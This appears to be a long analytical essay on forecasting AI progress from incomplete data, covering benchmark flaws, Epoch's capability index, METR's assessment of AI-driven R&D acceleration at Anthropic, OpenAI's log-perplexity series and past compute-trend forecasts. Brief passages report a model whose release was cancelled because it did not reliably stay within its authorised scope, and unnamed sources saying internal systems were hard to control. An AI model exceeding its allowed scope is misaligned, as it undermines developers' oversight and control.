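The publication rule can produce an informative cutoff anyway. METR publishes a horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. The current tasks are less likely to yield such an estimate for stronger models, so the strongest models are the most likely to be missing. Many forecasters who base their predictions on time horizons are therefore extending a series whose latest values are the least certain.

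### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software faults by automatically running each proposed fix against a set of tests. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. The news site The Decoder covered the announcement in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

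OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly would score only 84% if the tests rejected all 82 of those solutions. A trend fitted to the scores would then flatten below 100% even if coding ability kept rising.

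The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a faulty test. Memorization therefore raises scores while faulty tests lower them, and an analyst cannot assume that the two effects cancel out. OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the audit does not give the error rate for the rest of the benchmark.

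OpenAI sells models that compete on this test, so the withdrawal was partly a developer's decision. But OpenAI did not drop one disappointing result and keep the others, and anyone can still run the test. Epoch AI reached a similar verdict in September 2026, when it rated the benchmark "Flawed". The main loss for forecasters is that old and new coding scores no longer form one series.

### Models that outsiders score late or never

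Most public benchmark series leave out models that their developers do not release. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders know this model exists but have no comparable score for it.

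One cancelled release may have little effect on a trend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Epoch had tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. If the later version is at least as capable, the public record catches up after a short delay. The gap matters more if developers keep their strongest models private indefinitely.

Reports in November suggested that this could happen. TRT Haber, a Turkish news service, summarised an Axios article based on unnamed sources at two leading companies, who said both companies had systems far more advanced than their public models but were struggling to control them. The companies and other researchers were discussing whether to use the most advanced future models only internally, or to stop training new ones. If the sources are right, the best public models are only a lower limit on what developers have built. The article gives no scores,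 so a forecaster cannot tell how far ahead the internal systems are.

Delays affect a trend even when every model eventually appears. Epoch and METR both plot models by release date, though a model's abilities are largely fixed when its developer finishes training it. Suppose that capability at completion follows a + bs, where s is the completion date, and that each model comes out d years later. At release date t, the public sees

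a + b(t − d) = (a − bd) + bt.

A constant delay of d years lowers the line by bd and leaves the slope at b. If the delay grows by k years each year, models completed one year apart are released 1 + k years apart, so the slope by release date is b/(1 + k).

Epoch AI found that the frontier of its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, measured by release date. The table shows the effect of different delays if the true growth by completion date is also 14 points a year.

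| Delay before release | Growth by completion date | Growth by release date |
|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 14 points a year | 14 points a year, but 7 points lower throughout |
| Lengthens by three months each year | 14 points a year | 11.2 points a year |
| Shortens by three months each year | 14 points a year | 18.7 points a year |

Conversely, if delays have been lengthening by three months a year, the observed 14 points a year would imply that capability at completion grew by 17.5 points a year. Random variation in delays matters much less. If delays varied around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.2 years, a trend fitted over four years would be only about 3% too shallow.

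Delays may also depend on capability, for example because developers test stronger models for longer. If so, the average delay grows as models improve, and the slope measured by release date is lower than the true one. If all delays instead lengthen once, the frontier stalls and then resumes its old pace. A trend fitted across the stall would be too shallow, but one fitted entirely after it would be correct. Outsiders cannot distinguish either case from a change in the pace of development using public release dates alone. They need dated internal records, such as Anthropic's benchmark scores for its own models.

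### Joining models that took different tests

Costa's comparisons between old and new tests showed how uncertain a link between just two of them can be. A capability index uses many tests at once. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

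Analysts can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link their tests. Suppose an older test has a difficulty of 130, a newer one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 0.1. One model takes both and scores 88% on the older test, which puts its capability at about 150. It scores 38% on the newer test, so that test's difficulty must be about 155. If another model takes only the newer test and scores 50%, its capability is also about 155, on the same scale as models that took only the older test.

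Errors also spread through the connecting model. If its developer had trained it specially for the newer test and its score there rose to 50%, the test's estimated difficulty would fall to 150. The other model would then lose five points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate, though nothing about it had changed. In practice, many models connect each pair of tests, which reduces the effect of such errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

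The index fits only the available scores and does not fill the gaps with zeros or averages. This in effect assumes that a missing score would have been close to what the model's capability predicts. In Rubin's terms, it treats the gaps as ignorable. The assumption fails if developers omit their weak results. Suppose a model takes eight equally informative tests, each of which measures its capability with an error of about five points. If its developer publishes only the best four, the index will be about 3.6 points too high. Epoch's own tests reduce this bias but cannot remove it for benchmarks where only the developer has reported a score.

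The assumption also fails if models have different strengths, because the index gives each model a single number. The 2025 study found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The ranking of such a model depends on which of these tests it has taken. If it has no GeoBench score, its ranking won't reflect the low score it would have received.

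Compute estimates that analysts derive from past trends build the expected growth into the missing values. The index avoids this because Epoch's fit makes no assumption about how capability relates to a model's date, developer or compute.

Forecasters can also use the index to estimate time horizons that METR cannot measure. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months. But the conversion comes from models that METR could measure, and nobody has checked whether it holds for models with time horizons well above 16 hours.

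### The Bayesian revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Epoch changed how it fits the index. It had previously chosen the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared differences between actual and predicted scores, with a penalty on extreme values. Such a penalty normally pulls poorly measured models towards the middle of the scale, which could make a new frontier model with few scores look too weak. The new method uses wide, flat priors for capability and difficulty, so it has no comparable effect.

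The revised method calculates a range of plausible capabilities for each model, and Epoch reports the mean and a 90% interval. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty and every other interval is relative to them. Epoch recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so the scores of old models can change. An analyst should therefore take all the values for a trend from the same edition.

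The revision also changes how informative a near-perfect score is. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, uses a simplified model of the index to illustrate the problem. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, would place an AI model at 161.6 ± 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is about five times larger at 95% because scores near 100% barely change as capability increases.

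That calculation assumes the same amount of noise in every score. Epoch's new method instead gives each benchmark its own noise level σ and assumes that the noise shrinks near 0% and 100%. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation is

2σ√(μ(1 − μ)).

Under this assumption, a score of 95% leaves only about 2.3 times as much uncertainty about capability as a score of 50%, so near-perfect scores carry more weight than they would with constant noise. This is reasonable if the only errors are random and shrink as scores approach their limits. It is less safe for a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests can keep a very strong model's score well below 100% and cause the index to underestimate the model's capability.

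Epoch's current entry rule can also exclude very strong models from its index. In June 2026 a model needed at least four benchmark scores to qualify. It now needs at least four between 10% and 90%, after Epoch has adjusted the scores to a common range. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores. A model with ten scores above 90% and three around 60% would not qualify until someone tested it on a harder benchmark.

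## Cases where hidden figures were later shown

In November 2026, two leading developers disclosed figures that outsiders could previously only guess. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Both disclosures cover models the companies had not released, so they show where some of the missing points lie relative to the public trend.

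### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The newsletter thezvi, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, headcount and past gains in training efficiency.

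Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. The scores for those models are therefore Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. METR estimated how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. In a simple version of such a fit, the score at time t is

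S(t) = a + b·t + (k − 1)·b·max(0, t − t₀),

where b is the earlier growth rate, t₀ is the date of the break and k is the ratio of the new rate to the old one. METR's estimate of k is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much benchmark progress in the year after October 2025 as in the two years before it.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that it could not publish. Most project staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A ratio of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This range is slightly wider than the interval for the index, so the confidential evidence did not narrow METR's estimate. The Associated Press reports disagreements within the team.

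### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic had already published a lower estimate of the acceleration, about 1.7 times, in the system card (technical document) that accompanied Claude Haiku 5.5. METR said the estimates differed because it had included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the models' codenames. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR also lists an unreleased model from 2022. The estimate of 1.7 excludes the newest internal models, but METR's explanation does not establish that the estimate uses only released models.

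Although the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within METR's interval, that comparison is too crude because the two fits share most of their data and therefore many of their errors. If both use the same efficient method, the variance of the difference between them is roughly the variance of the fit with fewer models minus that of the fit with more models. METR's interval implies a standard error of about 0.16 in the logarithm of k, and the increase is 0.11 on that scale. The increase would be statistically significant only if the fit with fewer models had a standard error below about 0.17, making it almost as precise as the other fit. The hidden models probably lie somewhat above the public trend, but the two published ratios are weak evidence of this.

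Earlier estimates support the same conclusion. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated growth before and after several possible breaks. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released late in 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a ratio of 1.86, almost the same as METR's figure seven months later. With the break at the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio was 4.28, because the later slope then depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

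The newer models helped more in judging whether Mythos Preview marked a single jump or a lasting change of pace. After a single jump, later models would resume the old rate of about 15.5 points a year and gain about 8 points in six months. If the pace had instead risen to 1.9 times that rate, they would gain about 15. Models 2 to 4 finished training three to six months after the announcement, late enough for the two patterns to start to differ. As thezvi points out, an analyst who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos, but the internal models make that hard to defend. Brinsa similarly reports that the internal models made a lasting change look more plausible to METR.

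METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. If METR used public launch dates for the released models, the newest points would be too early by comparison, and the slope would be too steep. At 29 points a year, a two-month difference amounts to about 5 points. Using internal access dates for every model would remove this problem.

### Choices that mattered more than the hidden models

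METR's estimate is more sensitive to its assumptions than to the extra models. The 95% interval covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

| Estimate of growth since October 2025 | Ratio to earlier growth |
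|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main fit, with the newest internal models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's fits with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's fit with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The lower ratio in the fit with all developers may reflect which developers it includes. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If growth after October 2025 were the same in both fits, earlier growth would have to be about 36% faster across all developers than at Anthropic alone. METR lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 as a reason it might have overstated the acceleration.

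Outside analysts had met the same difficulty in the spring. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos appeared to be on trend on Epoch's public index but well ahead of trend on Anthropic's own. A commenter on the article then pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, so they were not the independent evidence they had seemed to be. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale, and the disagreement was about the conversion and the comparison group.

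Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would exaggerate its progress on AECI. METR has suggested that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks, which would make them look too weak compared with other developers' models. An evaluator would need to run the same unpublished tasks on several developers' internal models to find out which effect is larger.

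The confidential data settled whether training compute explained the acceleration, which the public record had left open. Forecasting AI Futures could not find reliable compute estimates for recent Anthropic models. It thought the Mythos jump might reflect an unusually large training run, in which case progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR, which had access to the compute figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to the use of AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

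In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought, and because faster individual work might not speed up the whole company, for example if every experiment has to wait for the same chips.

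### What METR could not publish

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

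Readers can therefore see the index result but not most of the other evidence METR weighed. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Publishing this material might not have ended the argument, but it would have let other analysts test METR's interpretation.

An outsider can use the ratio of 1.9 and its interval, and can extend Anthropic's trend at the faster pace. How long that pace will last depends on whether compute, data or new ideas will soon run short. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detail, and it was not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, as thezvi notes, so the missing evidence matters most for forecasts beyond 2026.

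### Public and private versions of one report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a closer comparison because METR read both the public version and a private one. The report covered February to July 2026 (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Its public version concluded that AI assistance had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

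The private version was closer to the threshold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic still added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

The central estimate was below 2 in both versions, but the public one omitted how far below. Anthropic published a censored value in the statistical sense, since readers learned only that the factor was between 1 and 2. A reader who took the midpoint, 1.5, would have assumed about half the speedup that METR calculated. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

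KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

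The factor in the risk report compares research with and without AI at one time, while the ratio of index growth rates compares growth in two periods. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI's contribution, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be speeding up current work by a factor of about 1.7. An analyst who treats every "2x" in these documents as the same measurement will see false contradictions.

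A smaller error affected the previous risk report, from February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. This imputation assumes the least acceleration, and in a small survey a single answer can noticeably change the result. METR also recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity record

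OpenAI's disclosure covers several years of models and uses a measure that does not depend on benchmark tasks. In the post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described log-perplexity as the main way the company tracks pre-training. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The quantity e⁻ᴸ is the geometric mean of those probabilities, which gives a more intuitive scale. The table uses OpenAI's figures and one that Microsoft later published for its own model.

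| Model | Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The series fell unevenly between GPT-4 and the mathematics model. As thezvi reads the chart, pre-training barely improved between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was the larger GPT-4.5, which scored close to the much later GPT-5.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and continued steeply to GPT-6.2, with a further gap to OpenAI's next internal model.

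OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, although AI systems helped design the most recent models. METR credited AI with a larger share of the acceleration at Anthropic. The two accounts concern different companies and use different measures, since AECI reflects every stage of training and log-perplexity reflects only pre-training.

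This difference also explains how OpenAI's models could improve greatly while the series stayed flat. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes happened while the series was flat. Epoch links them to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's measure leaves out. Pachocki concedes that reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its log-perplexity.

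For forecasting, the relevance of this series mattered more than its completeness. A forecaster with private access to it in December 2025 might have done worse than one who used public benchmarks. The previous three years of data suggested almost no progress in pre-training, although capabilities had risen quickly and pre-training was about to improve sharply.

### Does the flat stretch agree with compute estimates?

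OpenAI still has not published the training compute of these models, so analysts can check outside estimates only indirectly. Epoch had inferred that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's chart gives this some support because GPT-4.5 stands out from the models around it. A better pre-training score does not prove that a run was larger, but the opposite result would have counted against Epoch's argument.

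The size of the change is harder to judge because OpenAI's earlier formula relating prediction error to compute, L = aCᵇ + c, includes a floor c whose value for this test set is unknown. If GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, in line with the hundredfold increase between whole-numbered GPT models, the two published scores determine b for any assumed value of c.

| Assumed floor c | Expected fall if compute triples after GPT-4 | Expected fall if methods also double in efficiency each year | Effective compute needed to get from 0.91 to 0.76 |
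|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 140 times GPT-4's |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 360 times |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 760 times |

The second column assumes three times GPT-4's compute, which is Epoch's rough upper limit for most leading models of the period. A fall of 0.03 or 0.04 would look fairly flat next to the later drop, so the series roughly agrees with the compute estimates if training methods did not change.

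But methods presumably improved. The third column assumes that their efficiency doubled each year for 2.75 years. On that assumption, OpenAI's score should have improved by 0.08 or 0.09, as much as it did from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The company may have used the gains to build smaller models that cost less to run. The gains may also have helped more with other kinds of text than with the code in this test, or a change in the measurement may have hidden them.

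The last column shows effective compute, which combines raw compute with improvements in methods. If effective compute grew fivefold each year, it would increase about 280 times over three and a half years, which is within the range in the table. By this rough calculation, the steep fall in 2026 returned the series to about where steady fivefold growth would have put it. The calculation depends on two scores and an assumed compute ratio, so it cannot show whether raw compute alone kept to Epoch's fivefold trend.

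### The tokenizer and the test set

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, was concerned that the shape of the curve was a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little text outside its training data to use for the test.

A small test set alone would not easily produce this curve. If every model is tested on the same files, an unusually difficult file raises all their scores, and much of the error cancels when an analyst compares them. The content of the test is a more serious concern. OpenAI measured its models on its internal codebase, and acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. The same problem could affect later models to a lesser degree. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, the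 score would fall faster than general ability improved. Code written by OpenAI's own models could have a similar effect if it appeared in the test set, because later models might predict that style more easily.

Another possible artefact comes from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and o200k for GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so if the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each one is harder to predict, even for an equally good model.

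If o200k put 5% more code into each token, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so a model that still scored 0.91 would be better than GPT-4. The switch to o200k could hide an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 only if each new token contained about 10% more code. It could also hide improvement only once. If later models kept the same tokenizer, the switch could not explain a flat line from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, or the fall afterwards.

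Dividing by the amount of text instead of the number of tokens largely solves the problem:

bits per byte = L / (B · ln 2),

where B is the average number of bytes per token. OpenAI could address the tokenizer concern by publishing the series in this form. Scores on a second test set with little code would help to show whether the flat stretch reflects pre-training in general.

Epoch AI's public index scores GPT-4o (May 2024) at 128.8 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) at 135.8, with 90% intervals that do not overlap. Neither model reasons before it answers, so non-reasoning models were still improving across the industry during OpenAI's flat stretch. This is consistent with OpenAI's record, because the later leaders came from other companies and better post-training could have produced the gains.

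### Microsoft's comparable figure

Microsoft soon reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. According to thezvi, OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the two companies' models shared a tokenizer, which made the numbers directly comparable. He placed MAI-2 Base in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

This is the first figure in the series from a second company, and it confirms that another developer can run OpenAI's test. It does not resolve Ord's objection, because a flaw in the test set would affect both companies' results. An analyst also cannot estimate Microsoft's growth rate from one model. Suleyman called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and proposed comparing other companies by bits per byte, with different test sets.

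### Earlier expectations and the choice to disclose

The disclosures can also be compared with what well-informed outsiders had expected. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute make it hard to achieve. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of about 2 times is well above that range, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3. By September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, so its readers had some warning before METR's report.

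Two companies are too few to show whether hidden progress usually exceeds public progress. Both also chose when to disclose, and both had faster growth to report. If half of all leading developers had accelerated and only those were willing to open their records, the first two disclosures would both show acceleration. This problem would be smaller if developers published regularly on dates they committed to in advance, or if companies whose progress had slowed also released figures.

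Silence after these disclosures is equally hard to interpret. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains log-perplexity scores for Anthropic's models, but he has no private information. Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December following its stock-market listing, and thezvi argues that securities law could make a new disclosure before then risky. If that is the reason for the delay, it has nothing to do with whether the scores are good or bad. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said on 5 November that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress.

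## Forecasts made from series that had stopped

Analysts can also check a trend fitted to incomplete data by comparing its forecasts with later values once those appear. One of the clearest cases is a compute trend that OpenAI published in 2018, when developers still disclosed most of the figures needed to check it.

### OpenAI's compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes the first version's figure of 3.5 months. OpenAI selected results that were relatively well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate that compute. This excluded small runs and large runs whose developers published no details. OpenAI noted that companies'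 products might already be using compute on the scale of AlphaGo Zero, the largest system on its chart.

OpenAI warned against being confident that the trend would stop in the short term, and wrote that it could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough, but it did not forecast a particular value. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that runs growing this fast would soon become unaffordable.

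Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15, and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Over five years, the two rates diverge by a factor of

2^(60/3.4 − 60/5.7) ≈ 140.

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time gives growth of about 205,000 times, and the later estimate gives about 1,500 times. Sevilla and colleagues note that Lohn and Musser still used OpenAI's rate to project training costs in January 2022. Lohn and Musser concluded that such growth was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun.

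GPT-4 provides a later test of the 2018 trend. GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2.1×10²³ FLOP. A 3.4-month doubling time would have multiplied this by about 570,000 in the 65 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI's estimate is only 100 times AlphaGo Zero's, so extending the trend gives a figure about 5,700 times too high. Epoch's lowest confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of 31, but the trend fails even at the top of that range, where the extrapolation is still about 180 times too high.

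### Choice of models or real slowing

Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a trend to their data from roughly the period OpenAI studied, which helps separate the effect of choosing different models from the effect of including later years.

| Systems | Period | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's selection | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 |
| All | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 31 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) |
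| All | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 62 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| All | Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 93 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Large-scale | Sept 2015 to Dec 2017 | 7 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) |
| Large-scale | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 15 | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |
| Regular-scale | Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 24 | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) |
| Regular-scale | Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 47 | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) |

Including twice as many systems lengthened the doubling time for the early period only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.7 months. Growth fell from 1.06 to 0.98 orders of magnitude a year with the wider selection, and to 0.63 when the later years were added. The later data therefore account for about 80% of the difference between the two studies.

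But the 5.7-month doubling time for the whole period partly reflects a change in the mix of systems sampled, not only a slowdown. It is longer than the doubling time in either half because the fitted line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the second half starts about 20 times lower, at 5×10¹⁹. A single line fitted through both halves is therefore flatter than either. The AlphaGo systems probably raised the end of the first line, and the many smaller systems in the later sample lowered the start of the second.

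The slowdown is clearest among the large-scale systems, whose doubling time rose from 3.0 to 8.7 months, while the regular-scale trend hardly changed. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the explanation that OpenAI had mixed these two trends. However, they chose the large-scale systems by looking at the plot and then set a numerical threshold to match. Only seven of these systems date from the early period. They also warn that outliers easily dominate a trend in record-setting systems. When they include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, they report a doubling time for the records after 2015 of about a year in the text but 8.5 months in the table.

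Sevilla and colleagues list undisclosed large models as one possible cause of the slowdown, along with chip shortages, engineering difficulties and limited budgets. Hidden models are unlikely to explain all of it because they would have cost so much. The paper cites a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. To stay on OpenAI's trend until GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, a developer would have needed about 560 times as much compute, which would have cost about $19 billion at the same price per operation. Cheaper chips would have lowered that figure, but hardly enough for a company to spend it on one secret training run. Most of the slowdown at the top was therefore probably real, although hidden models could have made it look somewhat larger.

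Later forecasters allowed for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* started from a doubling time of about six months and assumed that growth would return to the slower pace of Moore's law after 8 to 18 years. It did not account for the possibility that developers would stop publishing the data.

### How many models exceed a compute threshold

Laws that apply to models above a certain amount of training compute created a need to forecast how many models would exceed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, predicted the number of released models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold in an American export-control framework. They fitted their forecasting model to 296 entries from Epoch AI's database of notable models, covering 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because it looked incomplete, as models enter the database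 months after release.

Their method first projects the world's total AI compute, with median growth of 4.1 times a year. It assigns 40% of this to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes with the formula

A(m) = mᵏ,

where m is a model's size relative to the year's largest and A is the share of training compute used by models of that size or smaller. Past values of k lie between about 0.9 and 1.1. With k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90% of the compute, and those in the next factor of ten receive 9%. The simulation draws models from each size range until it has used up the compute assigned to that range.

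The result depends strongly on the share of training compute that goes to the largest model. With k = 1, the number of models in each range is roughly 2.85 divided by that share, so each range contains about 6 models if the share is 50% and about 57 if it is 5%. Kumar and Manning vary the share between these values. The historical values of the share come from the same database, so an undisclosed record training run would distort them.

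| Models released by the end of | Above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90% interval) | Above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and all the observed counts fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but the data used to fit the model included these years, so this is a weaker test than a true forecast.

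They argue that their medians are closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate, because the database leaves out models that are not notable. The undercount should be small near the frontier, where most models are expensive or widely used enough to qualify, and larger at lower levels of training compute. As a possible correction, they lower k so that smaller models receive more compute. Setting k between 0.5 and 0.7 raises the 2028 median from 165 to 359 for 10²⁵ FLOP, but only from 81 to 113 for 10²⁶ FLOP.

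The argument is sound for models that the database omits, but it does not cover models listed without a compute value. These are concentrated at the frontier, where Kumar and Manning expect the undercount to be smallest. They acknowledge that their intervals cover uncertainty in the forecasting model's parameters but not selection in the database.

### Scoring the counts

Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 around the middle of that year. At that pace, the total would have reached about 42 by December, close to the median forecast of 45. But the 33 include the eight OpenAI and Google models with no numerical estimate. Without them, the count would be 25, and the forecast would have looked much too high.

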